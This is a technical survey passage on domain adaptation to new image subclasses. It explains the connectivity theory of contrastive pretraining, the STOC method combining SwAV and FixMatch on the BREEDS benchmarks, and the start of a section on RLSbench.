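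Two tasks are too few to establish a general ranking, particularly since SENTRY ties for first on one and falls behind DANN on the other with standard augmentation. Both tasks come from ImageNet, and each uses a single split into source and target subclasses. The comparison leaves out the methods CDANN and FixMatch. It also leaves out the tasks Entity-13 and Non-living-26, and standard training loses the most accuracy on Non-living-26. On the paper's third benchmark, which tests changes of style, DANN with strong augmentation did slightly better than SwAV.

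## Why contrastive pretraining can reach the new subclasses

Contrastive pretraining brings together views of the same photograph, and no photograph in Living-17 is supposed to show both an orangutan and a gorilla. Yet a classifier trained on source labels works much better on the new subclasses when SwAV's pretraining includes unlabelled photographs of them. SwAV keeps source and target features apart, so the gain doesn't come from merging them, as feature alignment would suggest. Shen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the source half of a superclass from its target half, such as gibbons and orangutans from gorillas and chimpanzees. The average error rate on Living-17 was 12.7% with SwAV's features and 18.0% with DANN's, where 50% would mean complete overlap. They explain how labels can transfer between separate groups with a theory that starts from the links augmentation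 creates between images.

### How augmentation links photographs

A tight crop of a dark, wrinkled hand could come from a photograph of a gorilla or of a gibbon. Shen and colleagues treat every image that augmentation can produce as a node in a graph. The strength of the link between two images is the probability that both arise as views of one original photograph:

$$S_+(x, x^+) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x^+ \mid \bar x)\big].$$

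Here $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar x)$ is the probability that augmentation turns the photograph $\bar x$ into $x$, and the average is over all unlabelled photographs from source and target. If the close-up of a hand can come from either animal, it is linked to other views of both gorillas and gibbons, so a chain of two links connects the animals.

The theory uses four link strengths, or connectivities.

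| Connectivity | Superclass | Source or target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | same | same | source ape and source ape |
| $\alpha$ | same | different | source ape and target ape |
| $\beta$ | different | same | source ape and source monkey |
| $\gamma$ | different | different | source monkey and target ape |

Its main condition is

$$\rho > \max\{\alpha, \beta\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{\alpha, \beta\} > \gamma.$$

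In an example from the paper, a sketch of a clock shows the same object as a photograph of a clock and has the same style as a sketch of a butterfly. It differs from a photograph of a butterfly in both object and style, so the link between those two should be the weakest.

For Living-17, $\alpha$ plausibly exceeds $\gamma$, since a gorilla probably shares more views with source apes than with source monkeys. It is harder to see why $\beta$ should exceed $\gamma$, which would require source apes to share more views with source monkeys than with target monkeys. Sketches share a style, but the source subclasses of Living-17 were simply chosen at random, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ should be about equal on average. Shen and colleagues estimate that $\beta$ is only slightly above $\gamma$.

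### Four groups and three features

To see how these links affect pretraining, consider only apes and monkeys, and treat each of the four groups as a single point. Let $\rho = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. If one view in a pair shows a source ape, the other then shows a source ape 40% of the time, a target ape 30%, a source monkey 20% and a target monkey 10%. With the points in the order source ape, source monkey, target ape, target monkey, the links are

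$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Shen and colleagues analyse the *spectral contrastive loss*, which is easier to study than SwAV's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)^\top \phi(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x)^\top \phi(x'))^2\big].$$

The first term of the loss pulls views of the same photograph together, and the second pushes random images apart. In this example, the features that minimize the loss make $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ proportional to the link between $x$ and $x'$, or as close to proportional as the number of features allows.

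When there are fewer features than points, the best approximation uses the eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that multiplication by $A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For example, multiplying $A$ by the pattern $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ gives 0.4 times the same pattern. The last two columns give the eigenvalues of the matrix's four eigenvectors for the numbers above and for a second example with $\rho = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$.

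| Pattern | Values at the four points | Eigenvalue | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Source or target | $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ | $\rho-\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Superclass | $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ | $\rho-\alpha-\beta+\gamma$ | 0 | 0.2 |

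If the network has three features, pretraining drops the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue. In the first example this is the mixed pattern. Each of the other patterns becomes a feature, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue:

| | Constant | Source or target | Superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source ape | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Source monkey | 1 | 0.45 | −0.63 |
| Target ape | 1 | −0.45 | 0.63 |
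| Target monkey | 1 | −0.45 | −0.63 |

The two labelled points differ only in the superclass feature, so a classifier trained on them relies on that feature and classifies both target points correctly. The source-or-target feature would let a domain classifier separate source from target perfectly, but it doesn't cause errors on the target points because it has the same value for both labelled points.

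In the second example, target apes share more views with source monkeys than with source apes. The superclass pattern now has the smallest eigenvalue, so pretraining drops it and keeps the mixed pattern. The mixed feature is 0.45 for source apes and target monkeys, and −0.45 for source monkeys and target apes. A classifier trained on the source labels every source image correctly and every target image incorrectly.

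DANN can make the same swap, but the correct matching satisfies its objective equally well. With contrastive pretraining, the links determine the outcome, and the labels flip here because $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$. The learner cannot check in advance whether $\gamma$ is larger, because estimating $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ requires target labels.

### From four points to many photographs

Shen and colleagues extend the example to $r$ superclasses, each with $n$ source images and $n$ target images. In their model, each pair of images is linked independently with probability $\rho$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$, depending on the groups the two images belong to.

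Theorem 1 is about a linear classifier that is fitted on source labels, using $r + 1$ features that minimise the contrastive loss exactly. If the main condition holds and $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least 0.999 the classifier's target error is below a bound proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\,(\min\{\alpha,\beta\} - \gamma)^2}.$$

The bound also depends on $r$ and on how strongly the classifier's training penalises large weights. The bound halves when the number of images doubles, and it becomes at least four times as large when the gap between $\gamma$ and the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ halves. The theorem does not give the constants, so it cannot be used to predict an accuracy for Living-17.

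With 17 superclasses, the theorem uses 18 features. One is constant, one separates source from target, and 16 separate the superclasses. These features leave out the 16 mixed patterns. By Proposition 2, a linear classifier on the same features can also tell source from target with low error. The distance $d$ in Ben-David's bound can therefore be close to its maximum of 1, and the bound then gives no useful limit on target error, even though that error is small.

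The model is much simpler than ImageNet, and Shen and colleagues call their setup "highly stylized". In the model, every target ape has the same chance of a link to a source ape. Suppose instead that the link strength to source apes is 0.5 for gorillas and 0.05 for chimpanzees, while $\gamma$ is 0.1 for both. The average $\alpha$ is then 0.275, which is above $\gamma$, but chimpanzees have stronger links to source monkeys than to source apes. The model also has no notion of some classes being more alike than others, so an ape is no closer to a monkey than to a crab.

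Exact matches between views of different photographs are also rare, so the real graph may have hardly any links between photographs. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues from simple experiments and mathematical examples that a theory must also consider which functions a network tends to learn. An image network usually gives similar patches similar features, and this may supply the missing links. If so, the connectivities that matter depend on the network as well as the augmentations, and Theorem 1 does not cover the network's effect.

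### Superclass directions in SwAV's features

If the theory describes real networks, information about the superclass and about the domain (source or target) should lie along different directions in feature space. Shen and colleagues tested this on SwAV's features for Living-17. They trained one linear classifier to recognise superclasses in the source, another to recognise superclasses in the target, and a third to tell source from target. They used target labels to train the second classifier, but only for this analysis.

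The weights of a linear classifier define a direction, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The source and target classifiers for the same superclass had an average cosine of 0.397, which corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees. Both were nearly at right angles to the direction that separates source from target, with cosines of 0.013 for the source classifiers and 0.016 for the target classifiers.

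The two low values fit the theory, but they are not strong evidence for it. Two random directions in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so almost any two unrelated directions would also give a low value.

The value of 0.397 is well above this chance level, so weights learned from gibbons and orangutans partly agree with weights learned separately from gorillas and chimpanzees. The agreement is far from complete, which is consistent with SwAV still misclassifying about a quarter of the target photographs. The same measurement on features from standard training would show how much of the agreement comes from contrastive pretraining.

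### Removing the photographs that link source and target

Shen and colleagues also changed the links and measured the effect on accuracy. They trained a classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs, and assumed that the ones it classified with low confidence supply most of the links between the two. They pretrained SwAV only on the photographs classified with the most confidence. This lowered target accuracy by 4% to 16% compared with pretraining on random subsets of the same size, across all five sizes they tried. Pretraining on the photographs classified with the least confidence also gave better results than using the most confident ones.

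The experiment used only four of the 17 superclasses. Shen and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on each superclass to separate its source half from its target half, and kept the superclasses where the network's accuracy was above 70%. The result therefore comes from the superclasses whose two halves were easiest to tell apart, and removing photographs might have less effect on the other 13.

The drop may also occur because photographs that are hard to classify as source or target show more varied poses and backgrounds, which could make them more useful for learning features in general. The comparison with random subsets controls for the amount of data but not for its variety.

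By contrast, when Shen and colleagues pretrained SwAV on a larger unlabelled collection of photographs that included the source and target, its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.0% on Living-17 and from 62.0% to 65.9% on Entity-30. The extra photographs may have created intermediate links between old and new subclasses, but more data could also have helped in other ways.

### A condition that leaves out $\beta$

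The earlier theory requires $\beta$ to exceed $\gamma$, which is the one requirement that is doubtful for Living-17. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei, Kumar and Ma) proves that contrastive features can transfer without it.

The four-point example shows why the requirement may be unnecessary. Let $\rho = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. The source-or-target pattern now has an eigenvalue of 0, so pretraining drops it and keeps the superclass pattern (eigenvalue 0.4) and the mixed pattern (0.2). Source apes have positive values on both features and source monkeys have negative values on both, so a classifier trained on them uses both. If it weights each feature by its value for source apes, a source ape scores $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ and a target ape scores $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. The target ape's score is still positive, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

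HaoChen and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Suppose there are enough features to reproduce every link exactly, and a classifier takes as its weights the average features of source apes minus those of source monkeys. Its score for a target image $x$ is then proportional to

$$w(x, \text{source apes}) - w(x, \text{source monkeys}),$$

where $w$ is the total strength of the links from $x$ to each group. The classifier calls $x$ an ape if it has stronger links to source apes than to source monkeys. Links within the source play no part.

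They contrast this with the theorem of Cai and colleagues on pseudo-labelling, which they interpret as requiring $\alpha$ to exceed $\beta$. Suppose one model learns to tell dogs from cats in photographs and is tested on sketches, while another learns to tell photographs from sketches using dogs and is tested on cats. Switching between these tasks swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so $\alpha > \beta$ can hold for only one of them, but Shen and colleagues found that transfer can work for both. Both tasks can satisfy $\alpha > \gamma$, because switching leaves $\gamma$ unchanged.

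The new theorem is also more demanding than Theorem 1, which allows any gap between $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ if there are enough images. HaoChen and colleagues' main theorem requires each target image's links to the right source group to outweigh any target image's links to a wrong group by a constant factor, and they show that a factor of eight works. Shen and colleagues roughly estimate that $\alpha$ is only about twice $\gamma$ in Living-17. A second theorem uses averages over each group instead of individual images, but it still needs a large ratio. It also requires each group to be well connected internally, because a source-trained classifier couldn't reliably label a set of chimpanzee photographs that had no links to other images.

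There is some evidence that $\alpha/\gamma$ matters more than $\beta/\gamma$. Shen and colleagues predicted SwAV's accuracy on 12 pairs of image styles from these two ratios, using the formula $(\alpha/\gamma)^{w_1}(\beta/\gamma)^{w_2}$. The best fit, with $w_1 = 14.9$ and $w_2 = 2.7$, explained 78% of the variation. Twelve cases of style shift are too few to settle what happens with new subclasses, but the result is consistent with a theory that leaves out $\beta$.

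### Classifying by average features

HaoChen and colleagues turned their analysis into a classification rule called *preconditioned feature averaging*. For each superclass $i$, the rule averages the features of the labelled source images. It also calculates a matrix $\Sigma$ from the unlabelled source and target images, which records how strongly the features vary in each direction:

$$b_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\big[\mathbf{1}[y=i]\,\phi(x)\big], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top\big].$$

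It then predicts the superclass with the highest score:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_i \; \phi(x)^\top \Sigma^{\,t-1} b_i.$$

With $t = 1$, the matrix has no effect and the rule compares an image with the average of each superclass. A larger $t$ gives more weight to directions in which the features vary a lot. HaoChen and colleagues expect these directions to carry more reliable information.

We can also interpret $t$ as the number of steps in a random walk. The walk starts at a target image and repeatedly moves to another image, choosing stronger links more often. The score for "ape" approximates the probability that the walk is among the source apes after $t$ steps. In the first four-point example, a walk from a target ape has a 30% chance of being at the source apes after one step and a 10% chance of being at the source monkeys. After two steps the chances are 28% and 20%, and after ten steps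 both are almost exactly 25%.

Longer walks therefore blur the difference between superclasses, which is why the theorem sets an upper limit on $t$. They can still help because a real network has too few features to reproduce every link, and the resulting errors shrink faster with each step than the useful signal does.

On this account, the network labels a gorilla "ape" because chains of shared views lead from the gorilla to labelled apes more often than to other labelled animals. The theory does not require the network to have a general concept of apes.

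To test their rule on BREEDS, HaoChen and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 for 800 epochs on unlabelled source and target photographs with the spectral contrastive loss. They compared the rule with a linear classifier fitted by logistic regression on the same features. The table gives target accuracies in per cent and shows the effect of averaging separately from that of the matrix.

| Classifier | Entity-30 | Living-17 |
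|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 46.4 | 54.7 |
| Averages without the matrix ($t = 1$) | 62.3 | 67.4 |
| Averages with the matrix ($t = 2$) | 65.1 | 72.0 |

Most of the gain came from plain averaging, which added 12.7 points on Living-17 and 15.9 on Entity-30. The matrix added another 4.6 and 2.8 points. The averages do worse than logistic regression on the *source*, so a likely explanation is that logistic regression uses small differences between the old subclasses that do not carry over to the new ones, and that averages are less able to use them.

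The results do not show how to choose $t$ in practice. Two steps beat one on both tasks, but a learner without target labels could not have made that comparison. The experiment also does not measure the links, so it supports the classification rule more directly than it supports the theorem's conditions.

### Augmentations that create the right links

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses how augmentation strength affects the links between random images from one class. At intermediate strengths some of the images are linked, and at high strengths every image is linked to every other. The paper's guarantees need only a connected graph, in which a chain of links joins any two images. The strength required for this depends on the number of images and their dimension. This analysis covers links within a class, but stronger augmentation can also create harmful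 links between classes. For example, a very tight crop of a gorilla's fur may look like a crop of a black bear's.

*Connect Later* (2024) found that pretraining with generic augmentations gave inconsistent results under distribution shift, but that accuracy improved when the later training on labelled images used augmentations designed for the particular shift. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to get this improvement without designing a new augmentation for each dataset. Their method mixes a labelled source image with an unlabelled target image. It blends the strengths of the two images' spatial frequencies, which mostly affect colour and texture, while keeping the source image's outlines. It then adds some of the target image's pixels.

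Wang and colleagues estimated the connectivities on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which source and target come from different camera locations. Shen and colleagues had said that contrastive pretraining does poorly on this dataset, and suggested that connectivity might explain why.

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\alpha/\gamma$ | $\beta/\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
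| Without the new augmentation | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| With the new augmentation | 0.212 | 0.030 | 0.051 | 4.16 | 0.59 |

Without the new augmentation, both ratios are below 1, so the theory predicts the low accuracy. With it, $\alpha$ is about four times $\gamma$, but $\beta$ is still smaller than $\gamma$, which violates the condition of Theorem 1. The method still scored 3 points higher than other general-purpose augmentations on F1, a measure that combines missed animals and false identifications. This is another sign that $\alpha > \gamma$ is the more important part of the condition.

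The method may not work as well for new subclasses. On iWildCam, almost any target photograph supplies the background of a new location, whatever animal it shows. On Living-17, only one target photograph in 17 shows an ape, so random mixing would usually combine an orangutan with an animal from another class, such as a crab, dog or parrot. Linking orangutans mainly to gorillas would require knowing which unlabelled photographs show apes.

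*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) extends the use of same-class links to domain generalisation, where the learner has labelled data from several source domains but no target images. Another extension, *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024), analyses unlabelled data that also include examples from new categories, which the model should reject.

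## Contrastive pretraining followed by pseudo-labelling

A classifier pretrained with SwAV still misclassifies about a quarter of the Living-17 target photographs, and pseudo-labelling is limited by the quality of its starting classifier. Garg and colleagues therefore applied pseudo-labelling after SwAV pretraining. They call the combination STOC ("self-training over contrastive learning") and tested it on all four BREEDS tasks.

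### The procedure

STOC first trains a network with SwAV on unlabelled photographs from both source and target. It then adds a superclass classifier and trains the whole network on the labelled source photographs. Finally, it uses FixMatch to train the network simultaneously on the source labels and on the network's own confident predictions for the unlabelled target photographs.

The comparison includes standard training, FixMatch without pretraining, and SwAV without FixMatch. Every BREEDS network was a ResNet-18 initialized with random weights. Standard training used strong augmentation, with random crops and flips, blanked-out patches and heavy distortions. FixMatch used the same distortions, so its lead over standard training cannot come from augmentation alone.

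Garg and colleagues chose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights by accuracy on held-out source photographs. They left the settings specific to SwAV and FixMatch at their original values. They used no target labels to make these choices, whereas Shen and colleagues had used target labels to tune DANN and SENTRY. Garg and colleagues also kept a fifth of the target photographs out of training and measured accuracy on those. The model is therefore tested on new photographs of subclasses that also appeared in its training data.

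### Results on the four BREEDS tasks

The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.3 | 45.5 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Pseudo-labelling (FixMatch) | 71.3 | 56.8 | 77.9 | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| Contrastive pretraining (SwAV) | 74.1 | 57.0 | 76.6 | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| Both (STOC) | 82.2 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

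Pseudo-labelling and contrastive pretraining each add about 11 points to standard training, and neither is clearly better. Combining them adds 17 points. The combination beats the better single method by 3.9 points on Entity-13 and 8.1 on Living-17, where the standard deviations are at most 0.3 points. Independent gains would add up to almost 22 points, so the methods overlap somewhat but mostly correct different mistakes.

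The baseline does not seem unusually weak. Su and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and measured 61.4% on unseen subclasses in Living-17 and 46.5% in Non-living-26, about a point above the figures here. The SwAV score on Living-17 is close to the 75.1% that Shen and colleagues measured with a larger network.

STOC comes close to what a network can achieve with target labels on Living-17, but not on Non-living-26. When Santurkar and colleagues refitted the last layer of a source-trained ResNet-18 on labelled target photographs, it reached 83.4% on Living-17, only about a point more than STOC. On Non-living-26, STOC reached 62.2%, far below the 76.6% they got by refitting a ResNet-50. The networks and test photographs differ between these studies, but a gap of 14 points suggests that unlabelled photographs are not enough for a network to tell many man-made objects apart.

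### A reliable feature and a misleading one

To explain why the methods help each other, Garg and colleagues built a small mathematical model. It has two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and every input consists of an *invariant* part $x_{\text{in}}$ and a *spurious* part $x_{\text{sp}}$. The invariant part is related to the label in the same way everywhere. The spurious part gives away the label in the source but carries no information about it in the target:

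$$\text{source:}\quad x_{\text{in}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma y w^*, \Sigma_{\text{in}}), \quad x_{\text{sp}} = y\,(1, \dots, 1),$$

$$\text{target:}\quad x_{\text{in}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma y w^*, \Sigma_{\text{in}}), \quad x_{\text{sp}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{\text{sp}}^2 I).$$

Here $w^*$ is a unit vector that the learner does not know. The component of $x_{\text{in}}$ along $w^*$ is exactly $\gamma y$, and $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$ adds noise with variance $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2$ in every direction orthogonal to $w^*$. In the paper's Example 1, $x_{\text{in}}$ has 5 coordinates and $x_{\text{sp}}$ has 20, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 = 0.05$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2 = 1$.

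We only need to track two numbers. Let $u$ be the position of $x_{\text{in}}$ along $w^*$, and let $v$ be the sum of the 20 spurious coordinates divided by $\sqrt{20}$.

| | $u$ (invariant) | $v$ (spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | $0.5y$ | $4.47y$ |
| Target | $0.5y$ | random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |

Standard training weights each number by how far it separates the labels in the source, which gives the score $0.5u + 4.47v$. On a target input this equals $0.25y + 4.47v$. The noise term $4.47v$ is usually much larger than the label term $0.25y$, so the sign of the score is right only 52% of the time.

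Pseudo-labelling makes this classifier slightly worse. Its pseudo-labels almost always match the sign of $v$, so training on them strengthens the dependence on $v$. While $v$ dominates, the ratio of invariant to spurious weight in each update is about $\gamma^2/\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$ times the classifier's current ratio. In Example 1 that factor is one quarter, so the share of $u$ keeps shrinking and accuracy drifts towards 50%. If $\gamma$ is at least as large as $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$, pseudo-labelling increases the share of $u$ instead, and Garg and colleagues prove that it then reaches near-perfect accuracy.

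### How the contrastive step changes the outcome

In the model, augmentation multiplies each of the 25 coordinates by its own random number between 0 and 1. It treats invariant and spurious coordinates alike because a learner would not know which are which. The contrastive loss brings the features of two views of the same input together and keeps different features uncorrelated. Training therefore keeps the directions in which inputs differ a lot but views of the same input differ little. In the target, the spurious coordinates are independent noise, so their direction is less stable than in the source.

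Garg and colleagues prove that the resulting features contain both parts but amplify the invariant one when the target noise is large enough. Example 1 shows the effect in numbers. If $w^*$ is spread evenly over its five coordinates, the two features that minimise the loss are

$$\phi_1 = 0.71u + 0.53v, \qquad \phi_2 = 4.88u - 0.59v.$$

In the source, $\phi_1$ equals $2.72y$ and $\phi_2$ equals only $-0.20y$, because the two terms of $\phi_2$ nearly cancel. A classifier trained on source labels therefore uses $\phi_1$ almost exclusively. Its score is $0.93u + 1.55v$, and it classifies 62% of target inputs correctly. That is better than standard training, but the classifier still gives the spurious feature too much weight.

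In the target, $\phi_2$ equals $2.44y - 0.59v$. The signal is about four times the standard deviation of the noise, so this feature alone would classify almost every target input correctly, but nothing in the source labels would lead a classifier to use it.

Pseudo-labelling on the target can supply that reason. Because 62% of the pseudo-labels are correct, they agree on balance with $\phi_2$, so training on them increases the weight on $\phi_2$. More pseudo-labels then become correct, which increases the weight further, until the classifier has nearly perfect accuracy. In Garg and colleagues' simulations, standard training and pseudo-labelling alone both stayed close to chance, contrastive pretraining did better, and contrastive pretraining followed by pseudo-labelling came close to the best possible accuracy.

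These calculations keep the features fixed, but FixMatch also changes them. Garg and colleagues tested the effect of changing the features in the same artificial problem. Without safeguards, the network memorised its own wrong pseudo-labels, and its accuracy fell below that of contrastive pretraining alone. When they added a confidence threshold, separate views for labelling and training, and continued training on source labels, accuracy was more than 20 points above that baseline.

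A confidence threshold is probably less effective at filtering out wrong pseudo-labels on BREEDS. Su and colleagues' ResNet-18 had an average confidence of 86.0% on the unseen Living-17 subclasses, far above its accuracy. Its confidence also separated correct predictions from wrong ones less well on unseen subclasses than on familiar ones. A more accurate starting classifier is therefore valuable. Su and colleagues did not test contrastively pretrained networks, whose confidence may behave differently.

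### Better features and a better last layer

The model predicts that contrastive pretraining improves the features and that pseudo-labelling mainly improves how the classifier uses them. Garg and colleagues tested this on real images by freezing each trained network's features and refitting only the last layer, once with target labels and once with source labels.

When the last layer was refitted on target labels, networks with contrastive pretraining were about 14 points more accurate than those without it, so their features separated the target superclasses better. Pseudo-labelling changed this accuracy little, but it raised accuracy when the last layer was fitted on source labels, so it made classifiers transfer better from source to target. Even after contrastive pretraining, a clear gap in accuracy remained between last layers fitted on source labels and those fitted on target labels.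 The theories of linear transfer described earlier do not predict this gap if their conditions hold exactly, so real augmentations and images probably satisfy those conditions only in part.

These figures are averages over eight datasets, including some with style shift, so the effect on BREEDS alone may differ in size. But the pattern fits the large gains from last-layer retraining on BREEDS.

### Is a new subclass like random noise?

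The spurious feature $v$ in the model resembles an image's background. Suppose that all the source apes were photographed in zoos and all the source monkeys in forests, while in the target either animal could appear in either place. The background would then predict the label in the source but not in the target.

New subclasses can break this assumption, because their features may be associated with the wrong label. In Living-17, the source bears are dark and some of the source apes are reddish, while the target apes are dark and the target bears are brown or white. A network that learned to associate dark fur with bears would tend to label dark apes as bears. Many gorillas would then get the same wrong label, and pseudo-labelling could amplify these errors.

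The invariant part is also idealised. In the model it has exactly the same distribution in source and target, as if gorillas had the same ape-like features as gibbons and differed only in irrelevant ways. A real network may have learned features that are neither invariant nor pure noise, such as long thin arms, which fit gibbons well and gorillas poorly.

The large gains on BREEDS suggest that misleading features of this kind do not dominate there, though average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some subclasses falls. The model shows how the two methods *can* complement each other, but it does not establish that dark fur or any other feature of real animals behaves like $v$.

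### The combination without subclass shift

If pseudo-labelling helps by removing a dependence on features that fail in the target, it should add little when there is no shift. Garg and colleagues tested this using only source data. They kept the labels for 10% of the training photographs, used the full training set as unlabelled data for SwAV and FixMatch, and measured accuracy on new source photographs. The table gives the results in per cent.

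| Method, no subclass shift | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pretraining | 91.2 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| Both (STOC) | 92.0 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 86.1 | 88.8 |

The pseudo-labelling step added 0.9 points on BREEDS and 0.8 on average over all eight datasets. Under subclass shift, it had added 6.1 points on BREEDS.

Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since a network at 88% accuracy has less to gain than one at 68%. But pseudo-labelling also removed a smaller share of the errors without the shift (7%) than with it (19%). On FMoW, a collection of satellite images, pseudo-labelling added only 1.4 points without a shift, and a ceiling effect cannot explain this because contrastive pretraining had reached only 43.1%.

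One explanation, based on the model, is that when labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, a classifier fitted on contrastive features already picks the useful ones, even with only a few labels. Under subclass shift, a classifier trained on labelled gibbons and orangutans can favour features that do not help with gorillas.

### Pretraining without the new subclasses

Garg and colleagues also repeated the contrastive pretraining using only source photographs. Together with the main results, this gives four cases that differ in where the unlabelled target photographs are used. In the first two rows below, training ends with the source labels, and in the last two it continues with FixMatch. The scores come from the paper's appendix and differ by up to 0.6 points from those in the main comparison.

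| Target photographs used in | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither step | 67.3 | 49.1 | 71.5 | 58.5 | 61.6 |
| contrastive pretraining only | 74.1 | 57.4 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| pseudo-labelling only | 75.0 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| both steps | 82.6 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 74.7 |

FixMatch without pretraining averaged 68.2% in the same set of results. Contrastive pretraining on source and target raised this by 6.5 points, while pretraining on the source alone raised it by 2.0, so about two-thirds of the gain depends on including the target photographs.

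Source-only pretraining also uses about half as many images, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. The smaller number of images is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Shen and colleagues got much higher accuracy from target photographs than from a similar number of source photographs.

This control helps show whether the network extrapolates to new subclasses or needs to see them. Only the first row of the table tests extrapolation, because it is the only one where training included no gorilla photographs, labelled or unlabelled. Its average of 61.6% is 4.1 points above standard training, while the full method gains 17.2 points. Roughly three-quarters of STOC's gain therefore appears only once the network has trained on photographs of the new subclasses.

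The paper's label for the pseudo-labelling-only row, "STOC (source only)", can easily mislead because only the pretraining is restricted to the source. FixMatch still pseudo-labels target photographs and trains the network on them, so 70.2% is not the accuracy of a network that has never trained on target subclasses such as gorillas.

The 4.1 points are uncertain evidence of a broader concept. Garg and colleagues found gains of 7.1 points on Living-17 and 2.8 on Entity-30, where Shen and colleagues found none. But Garg and colleagues used different augmentation for standard training and SwAV, so part of the gain may come from SwAV's crops and colour changes. The two studies also used networks of different sizes, and neither isolates the reason for the disagreement.

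Other ways of training on source images alone may do better. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests classifiers that learn what each superclass looks like and assign a new image to the superclass under which it is most probable. An ordinary classifier can rely on only the easiest clue to the label, but a generative one has to model the whole image. On Living-17 and Entity-30, generative classifiers had higher target accuracy than ordinary classifiers with the same source accuracy, and the effect was much stronger on Entity-30. The generative classifiers were trained from scratch on source images, so the gain did not come from seeing the new subclasses. However, the ordinary classifiers were those of Santurkar and colleagues, so differences in training could have contributed.

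A more direct test of STOC would be to use unlabelled images of gorillas, leave chimpanzees out of both the contrastive pretraining and the pseudo-labelling, and then measure accuracy on chimpanzees. If accuracy rose as much on chimpanzees as on gorillas, the network would have learned something about apes in general.

### Later work

No paper published from 2024 to 2026 seems to repeat SwAV followed by FixMatch on BREEDS. Researchers still use the benchmarks, but often for other purposes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for example, uses all four tasks to study how well one can estimate a model's accuracy on a new distribution.

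The closest recent method combines contrastive pretraining with feature alignment instead of pseudo-labelling. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains features on unlabelled source and target images with a contrastive loss and a domain classifier together, then freezes the features and fits a classifier on source labels. The paper tests this method only on datasets with style shift. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that source and target features have the same distribution and that the same features imply the same label in both domains. The swap of apes and monkeys described earlier satisfies the first assumption but violates the second, so the guarantee would not rule out such a swap on BREEDS.

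## RLSbench: a larger comparison with much smaller gains

In the STOC experiments, FixMatch without pretraining was 10.6 points more accurate on the new subclasses than standard training. RLSbench includes the same four BREEDS tasks in a much larger comparison, and there FixMatch leads by only 0.7 points on average. The two projects share three authors, including first author Saurabh Garg, and the STOC experiments reused RLSbench's code. Many of the usual differences between studies are therefore absent, which makes the disagreement easier to investigate.

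### Four targets for each task

Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to study changes in the images and in the label proportions at the same time. Methods for a pure label-proportion shift assume that each category looks the same in source and target:

$$p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y), \qquad p_S(y) \ne p_T(y).$$

RLSbench relaxes the first condition, so both the pictures of apes and the share of apes may change. It contains more than 500 pairs of source and target distributions, built from image, text and tabular datasets.

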